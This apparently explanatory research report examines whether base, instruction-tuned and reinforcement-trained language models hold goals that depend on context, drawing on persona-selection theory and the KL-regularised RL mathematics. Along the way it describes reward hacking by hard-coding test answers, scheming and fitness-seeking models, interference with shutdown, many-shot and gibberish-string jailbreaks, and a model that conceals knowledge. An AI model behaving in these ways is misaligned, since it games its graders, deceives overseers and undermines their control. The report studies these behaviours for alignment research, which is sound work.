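# How base, instruction-tuned and reinforcement-trained language models differ in how far their goals depend on context

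## The three kinds of model and what it means for a goal to depend on context

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies now let these models read mail, write software and operate computers, and in this work the models often behave as though they had goals. A model may pursue a goal under one set of instructions and drop it under another, or keep it in casual chat and abandon it in a coding task. Such a goal depends on context, which here means everything the model receives at the time of use: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation, the tools, the task and the apparent setting. When a goal depends on context, a safety test that finds no problem in the laboratory is poor evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

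According to one common view, a model trained only to predict text adopts whatever goals the prompt suggests, because it can simulate many different characters. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score, and on the same view it replaces these varied goals with ones that stay the same in every context. Judging this claim requires knowing what each kind of training does and measuring context dependence without mistakenly measuring something else.

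### Three ways of training a model

Almost every language model begins with pretraining. Developers collect a vast body of text, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. One such body of text, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). The result of pretraining, called a base model, has learned which continuations are likely but has not yet been trained to be helpful.

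Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant, usually in two steps. The model first trains on demonstrations, which pair requests with good replies. It then goes through preference training, which uses pairs of replies to the same request where a person or another model has marked the better one. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply a judge would prefer, and then reinforce the assistant for replies that score well. Or they can skip the reward model and raise the probability of the preferred reply directly (direct preference optimisation).

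Outcome reinforcement relies on a check that the answer is right. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, applied it straight to a base model, without any demonstrations, to make a model named R1-Zero. For each question the model wrote 16 answers. Fixed rules scored each one for correctness and for keeping to a set format, and the training step then compared every score with the rest of its group:

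advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ignoring the format score, suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the scores are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew much longer. Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a chain of thought.

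The three kinds of model can respond differently even to a simple request. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gave two DeepSeek models the prompt "Write me a short poem about a goldfish". V3, the assistant, immediately wrote a title and a poem. R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, wrote several paragraphs about bowls, fins, sunlight and rhyme schemes before writing the poem. A base model might also write a poem, but it might equally continue with "Write me a short poem about a cat", since lines like that often appear on the web in lists of classroom exercises.

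In this report, a grader is whatever does the scoring, whether a program, a reward model or a monitor. Graders can be wrong. In Lambert's example, a function should return the nth Fibonacci number, and three tests check that the inputs 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. A function that only stores those three answers would pass and earn the same reward as a real solution. Getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of R1-Zero's training because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large reinforcement learning runs.

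### Why the three kinds overlap

Preference training with a reward model is reinforcement learning, so an ordinary assistant may also be a reinforced model. It differs from a reasoning model mainly in what the grader checks and how much of the training uses that grader. Reasoning models, in turn, have usually been trained as assistants. Lambert notes that they still go through a large amount of preference training, as R1 did. DeepSeek-AI first trained R1 on thousands of demonstrations of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then trained the model on a second set of about 800,000 demonstrations, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a quarter of which did not involve reasoning problems. The last stage combined correctness rewards with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It ran for 1,700 steps, and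 the preference rewards were used only in the final 400 because longer exposure to them could lead to reward hacking.

Base models can now also learn from examples of assistant behaviour. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training stage of an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Late in base training, before any tuning into an assistant, the team deliberately added instruction data and reasoning traces, some of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. In a trial of one data mix, this addition raised the average score on base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7. If a base model trained this way acts like an assistant, the many examples of assistant behaviour in its training data may be part of the reason, along with its ability to predict web pages.

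The training paths of the Olmo models also overlap. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the same models, reports that Olmo's Instruct version starts from a checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of the reasoning version and finishes with the same reinforcement stage. So the model labelled "instruction-tuned" has been trained on reasoning demonstrations and with reinforcement.

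For these reasons, comparing one company's base model with another's reasoning model gives almost no evidence about reinforcement. Olmo's RL-Zero models are more useful because the team applied reinforcement directly to the base model, so the two differ only by that stage. R1-Zero allows the same comparison, although its prompt template described a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the context still included an assistant. The output-diversity study adds another control by running the reasoning models with an empty chain of thought filled in beforehand, which separates the effect of training on the weights from the effect of reasoning at length.

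### What counts as pursuing a goal

In the behavioural sense, a system pursues a goal when assuming that it is optimising for that goal predicts its actions well. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) explains a definition of this type with a mouse in a maze. The mouse has the goal of reaching the cheese if "it is heading for the cheese" predicts its movements. Purely random moves get the lowest score and uniquely optimal moves the highest. The paper then objects that the definition leaves open what counts as *wanting* cheese, which it argues no formula can settle apart from social practice. The objection seems right, but it matters less for comparing models than for judging whether any one of them has a goal. Applying the same scoring rule to three models can show which of them varies more, even if we haven't settled what wanting is.

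The prediction does have to hold when circumstances change. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes behaviour based on brittle rules of thumb, which stop serving the apparent goal when the inputs change slightly, from behaviour that adapts to new circumstances and still serves the goal. He treats this as a matter of degree and places humans somewhere in the middle. A bond trader's instincts, for example, may work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but fail in cryptocurrency. Similarly, a model can look thoroughly goal-directed on its training tasks when it has only learned habits that fit those tasks.

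### A measure of goal consistency

Let p(g,c) be the share of runs in which a model pursues goal g in context c. The mean of p(g,c) over contexts measures how often the model pursues the goal on average, and the variance measures how much this depends on context. The standard deviation is easier to read than the variance because it is on the same scale as p(g,c). A model with high goal consistency has a low standard deviation.

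In an invented example, models are asked to pick a number, and g is giving an even one. Researchers test them in a chat and in a coding task, and each prompt includes a hint that the grader wants either even numbers or odd ones, which makes four contexts. Model A gives even numbers in 50% of runs in every context. Model B always gives even numbers in the chat and never in the coding task, whatever the hint. Both models have a mean of 50%, but the spread is 0 for Model A and 0.5 for Model B.

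Model A is perfectly consistent across contexts, but its 50% rate is what random choice would produce. A low spread shows that behaviour does not vary with context. Only a rate well away from chance suggests that the model has a goal.

Sampling noise also inflates the observed variance between contexts. A rate measured from n runs has a noise variance of about p(1−p)/n, where p is the true rate. With 20 runs per context, Model A's measured rates would have a variance of about 0.25/20, or 0.0125, which is a standard deviation of about 0.11, even though its true rate is the same in every context. To correct for this, the analyst should subtract the average noise variance from the observed variance. Model B needs no correction because its rates are exactly 0 and 100%, but few real models have rates this extreme.

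*Just Do It!?* (2025) tests computer-use agents for blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a task regardless of whether doing so is safe or feasible. Claude Opus 4 showed this tendency in 63.3% of cases under the default system prompt and in 21.1% when a "reflective" passage was added. The mean across these two contexts is 42% and the spread is 0.21. The same addition slightly raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, so the direction of a context effect can differ between models.

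Raw spreads mislead when a behaviour is rare. A model that pursues a goal in 1% of runs in one context and 5% in another has a spread of four percentage points, the same as one that goes from 50% to 54%, though the rare behaviour has become five times as common. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Going from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% or from 96% to 98% roughly doubles the odds in each case. However, rates of 0 and 100% have no finite log-odds, and Model B has both, so it makes sense to look at raw spreads as well as odds.

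### A goal that varies, and actions that vary under one goal

Model C gives even or odd numbers, whichever it infers the grader wants.

| Model and behaviour counted | Chat, even wanted | Chat, odd wanted | Code, even wanted | Code, odd wanted | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, gives an even number | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| B, gives an even number | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
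| C, gives an even number | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| B, gives what the grader wants | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| C, gives what the grader wants | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Models B and C depend on context to the same degree if the goal being measured is producing even numbers, but C does not depend on context at all if the goal is pleasing the grader. C's actions change because its information about the grader changes, while its goal stays the same. Most of the disagreement about reinforcement and goals involves this distinction. When a reinforcement-trained model behaves well in one setting and badly in another, its goals may differ between settings, or a single goal of seeking reward may produce both behaviors.

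We can tell B from C in the table only because the setting and what the grader appears to want vary independently. If every chat had come with a grader that wanted even numbers and every coding task with one that wanted odd numbers, the two models would have behaved identically.

Any behaviour can be made to fit a constant goal if the goal has enough clauses. Model B's goal, for example, could be "even numbers in chat, odd numbers in code". A researcher can guard against this by fixing the goal in advance and testing it in a new context. Suppose the grader now wants multiples of three. "Please the grader" predicts a switch to multiples of three, while "even in chat, odd in code" predicts that Model B will carry on as before, because that goal doesn't depend on the grader.

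Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, did something like this at scale. They varied 12 features of the context independently across 11 test environments and 23 models, and looked at how the rate of unsanctioned behaviour changed rather than at the rate itself. The rate alone is consistent with too many motives. A model that seldom interferes with its own shutdown may care little about survival, or it may merely be reluctant to meddle with processes that people have set up, and these dispositions lead to different behaviour when a threat to the model does not look like a shutdown. Comparing cases in which interference would work with cases in which it would not is a more direct test of whether the model is trying to survive. In their data, whether an unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose made only a small difference. They read this as some evidence that consequences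 do not strongly drive such behaviour, but cautioned that the cue was subtler than most of the others and the models may not have registered it.

A clear change in how often a model does something can have more than one explanation. In one environment, a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. Recent Claude models almost never failed to send it unless the scenario set the AI's goals against those of the humans. This could mean that the conflict activated a goal in the models. But the researchers found in the transcripts that the models often asked the user for clarification, and they think the change may have a benign explanation, which is that a tenser situation gives the models better reason to ask.

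### Lack of ability can look like lack of a goal

If a fifth context put the hint about the grader inside a puzzle that Model C cannot solve, the model's success at pleasing the grader would fall to 50% and its spread would rise, even though its goal had not changed.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by measuring performance against what the model could have managed:

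goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result given its abilities − random result)

They gave models simulated blocks to stack and a noisy tool for measuring them, and used separate subtasks to estimate each ability. Suppose random choice builds a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's measuring skill would build a 17 cm one, and the model builds a 16 cm one. It scores 0.5 because it achieved half the possible gain over random choice. A model that measures poorly still scores 1 if it uses all the skill it has. Every model they tested took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job, so part of the shortfall came from not using abilities the models had. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across tasks, and in a test on one model, a prompt to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. That hints at a fairly stable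 trait, but the tests covered only one toy world and goals stated in the prompt. The tests also excluded reasoning models, which kept making up the environment's replies.

Another approach is to change the setting while keeping the difficulty constant. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through grid mazes. It made more mistakes as the mazes grew larger and denser, but reflecting, rotating or transposing a maze, or swapping its start and finish, produced no significant change on any measure. The mistakes are therefore more likely due to difficulty than to a weakening goal. However, a useless key sometimes drew the model away from the finish. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards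 it.

The ability problem is worst in comparisons between reinforced models and their base models, because outcome reinforcement makes models much better at hard problems, as R1-Zero's gain on AIME shows. A reinforced model will therefore often pursue a goal successfully in contexts where its base model fails, and its success rates will look more even across contexts, whether or not reinforcement changed its goals. To count as evidence about goals, a comparison has to use tasks that both models can do or correct for the difference in their abilities.

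## Why text prediction should produce goals that change with the prompt

Predicting text well depends on recognizing what kind of writer produced it. A forum post that opens with a complaint about vaccines will probably continue differently from a medical textbook, and a model that doesn't account for the difference will predict both badly. Writers have aims, such as winning an argument or selling a car, and those aims affect which words come next. A good model should therefore infer a writer's aims from the opening lines and continue the text accordingly.

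A persona is a character, with traits and aims, that a model can simulate in text. According to the simulator account, which several writers developed from 2022 onwards, any goals in a base model's output belong to a persona. The model can simulate many personas with conflicting goals, and the prompt makes some more likely than others.

### One network, three kinds of author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 ten-statement articles, each by a single author, and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels.

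Of the articles the network then produced, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% fitted a B-type author and 36% fitted only an O-type. The articles contradicted one another, but most kept to one consistent outlook. Andreas could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. That may be close to the highest accuracy possible. If the two sets don't overlap and each token is one statement, one O-type article in 16 would by chance begin with five statements from the same set, and at that point it would look the same as an A-type or B-type article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

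Andreas argues that only the individual authors a model simulates in context have beliefs, and that a model trained on people who disagree about a question has no belief of its own about it. The same argument applies to goals.

Andreas also reviews evidence from real language models, including results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, about 38% of a model's answers were true. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience lowered it to below 20%. Neither prompt contained facts that would help with the questions, so many of the wrong answers resulted from the kind of writer the model was imitating. Lack of knowledge probably explains some of the 42% of answers that were still wrong under the best prompt.

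### The mixture formula

The simulator account fits in one line:

p(y|x) = Σₖ p(k|x) · p(y|k,x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible continuation and k is a persona. The first factor, p(k|x), is the probability of persona k given the prompt. The second, p(y|k,x), is the probability that this persona would continue with y. Summing the product of the two over all personas gives the model's probability of writing y. A persona's goals affect the second factor because they affect what it would write. Changing the prompt can change the first factor enough that a persona with different goals becomes the most probable.

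By Bayes' rule, the first factor, p(k|x), is proportional to p(k) times p(x|k), where p(k) is how common the persona is before the prompt is taken into account and p(x|k) is how likely that persona is to produce the prompt. In the encyclopedia, the three types of author are equally common. Suppose an article opens with a statement from the A set, and that the two sets are the same size and don't overlap. A B-type author would never write that statement, and an O-type author is half as likely as an A-type author to write it, so the probability is now two thirds for A and one third for O. After five A statements in a row, the odds of A over O are 32 to 1, which gives A a probability of 97%.

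Two runs from the same short prompt can also end up with different personas, because the model doesn't settle on one in advance and each sentence it happens to produce narrows the choice. A goal that appears in 50% of runs may therefore reflect a mix of two personas, one that always pursues it and one that never does. If so, several decisions within the same run should all go the same way, whereas they would vary if the model chose at random each time.

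*R²A* (2026), which studies how to give models personas suited to a task, writes the formula with an integral over persona states in place of the sum. It treats the formula as a description of behaviour and does not assume that the network has separate modules for choosing a persona and acting it out. The formula would fit any behaviour if we could invent a new persona for every output. It becomes a real theory only if we also claim that the personas come from the training text and keep their traits from one context to the next.

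The account also gives a reason to think the network has no goal apart from those of its personas. In pretraining the text already exists, so the model's guess at one token does not change the tokens that follow. Training therefore never favours a guess for its effects on later text, such as making that text easier to predict. Supporters compare the network to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking an exam but do not have the goal of passing it.

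The word "simulate" can mislead, however, because predicting a text perfectly can require abilities that its writer never needed. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list started from the factors, but a predictor sees the product first and would have to factor it. A network may therefore contain a lot of machinery that belongs to none of the characters it simulates. This machinery need not have goals, but we can't assume that everything inside the network is part of a persona.

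### How tuning could make goals steadier

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the account to assistants such as Claude, made by their employer, Anthropic. They do not claim the basic idea is new. A base model already works as a crude assistant if the prompt is laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant". At that stage the Assistant is one more character in a text, and could be helpful, rude or manipulative. In post-training (all training after pretraining), every example is evidence about this character. Versions of the Assistant that would have given the example's reply become more likely, and the rest become less likely. Marks and colleagues expect a range of possible Assistants to remain after post-training, and the prompt can still change how likely each one is.

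A made-up example shows how much this could steady a model's goals. Suppose there are only two personas, the Assistant and a rival, and the prompt is 20 times more likely under the rival. Bayes' rule divides the Assistant's odds by 20. If both personas start with a prior of 0.5, the Assistant's odds fall from 1:1 to 1:20, and its probability falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. If tuning has raised the Assistant's prior to 0.999, its odds fall from 999:1 to about 50:1, and its probability falls only to about 0.98.

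Suppose the Assistant always pursues some goal and the rival never does. The prompt cuts the rate at which the untuned model pursues the goal from 50% to about 5%, and the tuned model's rate only from 99.9% to about 98%. By the difference in rates between contexts, tuning has made the goal far more consistent. But the odds of pursuing the goal fall twentyfold in both models, so a researcher who compared odds would conclude that the prompt affects them equally. The same change in odds lowers the tuned model's rate much less because that rate starts so close to 100%.

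More cues would noticeably shift even the tuned model. A second, independent cue of the same strength would lower its probability for the Assistant to 0.71, and a third would lower it to 0.11. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks in a similar way. The user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model comes to treat them as overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything.

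Tuning could also change the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. If the training conversations include rude or manipulative users and the Assistant keeps its character throughout, a manipulative message becomes weaker evidence that someone else is speaking. If the ratio dropped from 20 to 2, the Assistant would keep a probability of 0.33 even with a prior of only 0.5. Some base models may also start with a fairly high prior on the Assistant, since developers such as the Olmo team now add assistant-style data before any tuning.

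Real training seems more complicated than raising one prior. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured, in log-odds, how attributes of a persona shift a model's answers before and after training. Scaling the earlier effects by a separate factor for each combination of attribute and task predicted answers to 45 new questions better than scaling them all by the same factor. The evidence was clearest for the OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 models and varied for the others. Training could make a model more responsive to personas overall but less responsive to a particular attribute. A prompt that easily changes one of a tuned model's goals may therefore leave another unchanged.

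### Does tuning select a persona or build one?

If post-training mostly selects a persona that already exists, the base model's personas should still be recognisable inside the finished assistant. To look for them, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to a trait. Directions taken from early in pretraining still steered the same trait in the fully trained model, and training seemed to change mainly how strongly the model expressed it. This is good evidence that mechanisms from pretraining survive, but weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing important, because a new mechanism could work alongside the old ones.

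Marks and colleagues report that features (patterns of internal activity that represent a concept) mostly carry over from base models to assistants, and that the same features often describe both the Assistant and characters in stories. A direction in internal activity that distinguishes assistant-like characters also exists before tuning. But some features appear only after post-training. In one study these were less than 1% of the total, and many related to refusals or chat formatting. Marks and colleagues also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret. If so, current methods would make the theory look better supported than it is.

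Behaviour offers another kind of evidence. A model fine-tuned only on archaic names for birds may answer other questions as though it lived in the 19th century, and give the number of American states as 38. Under the persona account, the model should infer what sort of person would use those names and answer as that person would, even though the training data doesn't mention the number of states. Emergent misalignment, in which training on insecure code leads to malicious behaviour on unrelated tasks, has a similar explanation.

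*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tried to establish a persona from the start by including an assistant guided by a written constitution in the pretraining data. The researchers then excluded examples citing certain of its articles from post-training. The finished model still cited those articles, so values that appeared only in pretraining carried over to the assistant. However, the fall in misaligned behaviour depended on post-training data that matched the pretrained persona, so later training still had to connect that persona with the Assistant.

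*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that is harder for the theory to explain. It trained models on third-person stories about humans and found that the Assistant took on traits from characters it resembled. If models treat training examples as evidence about who the Assistant is, stories about someone else should provide very little evidence. The result makes sense if similar characters share internal machinery, so that changing one also changes the others. But this is a looser idea than Bayesian selection, and to predict how far a trait will spread, we would need to know which characters the model treats as similar.

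### Is there anything behind the Assistant?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether researchers who knew the Assistant's traits and aims perfectly could predict everything the system does. In particular, they ask whether all of the system's agency belongs to the Assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred result.

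On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a popular image of a tentacled alien wearing a friendly mask, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. It could stop playing the Assistant in an unusual situation, and studying the character would give little warning. On the opposite "operating system" view, the network is a neutral engine that runs characters as a computer runs programs, so all the goals belong to the characters, although post-training may add simple extras such as a content filter.

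Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities between these two. The network might simulate a hidden actor who plays the Assistant and sometimes distorts the role for its own ends. It might instead simulate a whole story in which a helpful assistant is due to become corrupt, although the character has no such plan. Or the network might contain a router, a simple mechanism that switches between personas. If developers train a model to keep users engaged, the router could learn to estimate when the user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement in every conversation, even if no single character cared about it.

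On the operating system view, the first factor in the mixture formula, p(k|x), is only a guess about which character fits the text. With a router, this factor also depends on what choosing each character will achieve, so it reflects a goal. The persona and its apparent aims would then vary while that goal stayed constant, much as Model C's numbers varied while it continued to please the grader.

One main argument for the operating system view is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the model already has. The evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn encryption schemes rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The other main argument is that a base model can already simulate people pursuing all kinds of goals, so adapting one of these simulated people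 is an easier way to fit the training data than building a new agent. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into various kinds of limb.

Neither argument rules out other forms of agency. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from randomly initialised networks, which had no human characters to draw on. More post-training creates more opportunity for something similar to form inside a language model. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the full post, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how assistants behave now, but less confidence that they are the whole explanation or that the theory will hold as post-training becomes longer and more intensive. Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that the theory became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training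 grew substantially, but they base this on experience and offer no measurements.

Experiments outside the usual chat format give some evidence, but it is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats as plain text, without the chat layout, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. A strong shoggoth should have coherent goals outside the chat format too, but Marks and colleagues generally see no more sign of such goals there than in base models.

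A coin-flip experiment gave a different result. In the prompt, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one that it tends to avoid. The text broke off just before the outcome of the toss, so the model had to continue the user's words. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pattern held across many variants, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of around 50%.

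A pure simulator of users should have no reason to favour either side of the coin, so a preference for one side counts against the strictest operating system view, in which tuning changes only the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, that it may have learned to write stories that turn out as the Assistant would want, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that tuning affects more than the character developers meant to train.

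### What would count against the account?

This theory is flexible enough that it could explain almost any result after the fact, so results that researchers predict in advance deserve more weight than explanations they find afterwards. For example, if training on insecure code had not spread to other behaviour, the explanation might have been that most insecure code comes from careless programmers and very little from malicious ones. But malice only has to become more likely than it was before training, even if it stays unlikely. It would have been harder to explain why training on archaic bird names changed nothing else, because those names are surely more typical of 19th-century writers than of modern ones, though someone could have said that plenty of modern people enjoy old words.

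Two cases show the difficulty. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was, replied that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. People seldom contradict themselves over simple sums. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who knows arithmetic and one who tends to answer "no" to simple yes-or-no questions about it, perhaps expecting a trick. In the other case, strings of near-gibberish found by computer search make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. It is hard to see why the Assistant's character would lead it to comply because of gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that the string exploits a bug in the network, which still simulates the Assistant, but badly.

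Either explanation may be right, but "it was simulating the character badly" can excuse any failed prediction unless it comes with a prediction of its own. It does make one about the strings. The search looks for text that makes the reply begin with something like "Sure, here's", and on the persona account, the model then continues in character as someone who has agreed. If so, compliance should mostly disappear when researchers keep the string but force a different opening. Continued compliance would count against the explanation.

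A more general check is whether the departures from character achieve anything. Mistakes due to limited ability should serve no particular goal and become rarer as models improve. The muddle over 3 + 5 looks like this kind of mistake, so it is weak evidence against the theory. Departures that kept leading to the same result under many different personas, and did so more effectively in more capable models, would be strong evidence of a goal outside the personas. So would a base model that kept working towards one goal whichever character it was simulating, unless the training text gave all those characters that goal. A strange goal is not enough evidence by itself, because it may come from the training text. When researchers prompted Claude Opus 4 to reveal a secret goal, it talked about making paperclips, a goal that fiction and essays about AI have made famous.

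Examining the network's internals could also help. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who does not know. The answers would be identical, but a detector that recognises the internal signs of a character lying should respond to Alice and not to Bob. If the detector did not respond, but the model was using its knowledge of the Olympics to decide when to switch to Bob, the deception would be in the switching, and neither character's traits would explain it.

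## The argument that reinforcement learning makes goals independent of context, and its weak points

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pretraining, the model writes the text it trains on, so an early choice can decide whether the final answer earns a reward. Some researchers expect this difference to give models goals that no longer depend on the prompt. Their argument runs roughly as follows, where an environment is a type of task together with its tools and its grader:

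1. Developers reward a model for outcomes, such as a correct answer or a working program, in many different environments.
2. One general aim, such as getting a high score from whatever grader is in use, does well in all of them.
3. Training favours this aim over a collection of separate habits, because every environment strengthens the aim, while each habit gains strength only in its own environment.
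4. The model then carries the aim into contexts it never met in training.

The first two steps are easy to accept, at least for models trained on mathematics, programming and computer use together. Most of the disagreement is about the third and fourth.

### Three versions of the argument

One version of the argument emphasises the length of tasks. In a one-step task, an action mostly has to be good in itself, but in a task with several hundred steps, most actions, such as logging in to a server that the model will need, earn reward only through what they make possible later. Supporters expect a model trained on long tasks to become a consequentialist, a system that chooses actions for their results. They expect this effect to be stronger when reinforcement learning makes up more of the total training, when tasks are longer, and when tasks require more general problem-solving.

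They also expect pretraining to delay the change, because it shapes the weights first. A helpful persona seldom interferes with solving a mathematics problem, so reinforcement learning puts little pressure on the model to lose it. This version of the argument explains why a model would learn to plan, but not why its goals would become independent of context, since a very good planner could still take its goals from the prompt.

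*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, addresses the gap more directly. A fitness-seeker aims to influence how the deployed AI behaves, or aims at something that leads almost directly to such influence, such as reward. This is a single goal that applies in every context. Training might favour this goal because training strengthens widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances, or because it generally tends towards simpler solutions. Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and expects any real ones to have mixed motives.

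The idea of fitness-seeking comes from a broader theory, the behavioral selection model. According to this theory, training favors the cognitive patterns whose actions during training do most to keep those patterns in the model. A cognitive pattern is a piece of internal processing that influences what the model does. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three main candidates for what training might favor. One is the fitness-seeker. Another is the schemer, which has a long-term goal of its own and seeks selection because this will later give it power. The third is the kludge, a collection of narrower aims that together score well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests and flattering users.

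If all three are well adapted, they behave the same way during training and differ only afterwards. Selection on behaviour therefore can't establish step three, because it would also preserve a good enough kludge. The case for one general aim needs another basis, such as a preference for simplicity, but nobody has a precise account of what counts as simple inside a large network.

Simplicity may help more against schemers, which need an extra piece of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only while this serves my long-term goal". Redwood Research suggests that if this reasoning never changes an action in training, it might gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. According to the follow-up post, the selection model also omits the effects of a model's own reflection on its motives, which might matter more than selection.

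### What the mathematics guarantees

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the one it started from. For a context x, let π_ref(y|x) be the starting model's probability of output y, π(y|x) the trained model's probability, and r(x,y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The number β sets the weight given to the divergence.

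Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible π. The derivation starts by defining

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). With this in place of the reward, the π_ref terms cancel and the quantity to maximise becomes

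β log Z(x) − β Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π*(y|x)]

The first term does not depend on π. The second subtracts β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The optimum is therefore π*.

Suppose a strategy has a starting probability of 1%, it earns a reward of 1 where every alternative earns 0, and β is 0.2. The reward multiplies the strategy's odds by exp(1/0.2), or about 148, which raises them from 1:99 to about 1.5:1, a probability of 60%. Raising the probability further would increase the penalty more than the reward. A model that always used the strategy would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net of 0.08. The 60% model has an average reward of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.42, for a net of 0.18.

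In a second context, all strategies earn the same reward, so the exponential factor is the same for every output and cancels, and the strategy stays at 1%. Rafailov and colleagues prove the general rule that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimum unchanged.

Before training, the rate was 1% in both contexts, a spread of 0. After training, it is 60% in one and 1% in the other, a spread of about 0.3. Taken alone, the formula therefore implies that training makes the goal *more* dependent on context, contrary to the argument.

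Suppose the reward instead favours the strategy in both contexts, with starting rates of 1% and 10%. When β is 0.2, the rates rise to 60% and 94%, and the spread grows from 0.045 to 0.17. When β is 0.1, they rise to 99.6% and almost 100%, and the spread falls to 0.002. Strong reinforcement can therefore even out a goal across the contexts it covers, although the odds in the second context remain 11 times those in the first.

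Settings used in practice can be far stronger than these. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a commonly used β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by more than 10⁴³ at the optimum. Developers can also set β to zero, which *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes as maximising reward alone. The optimum then puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*.

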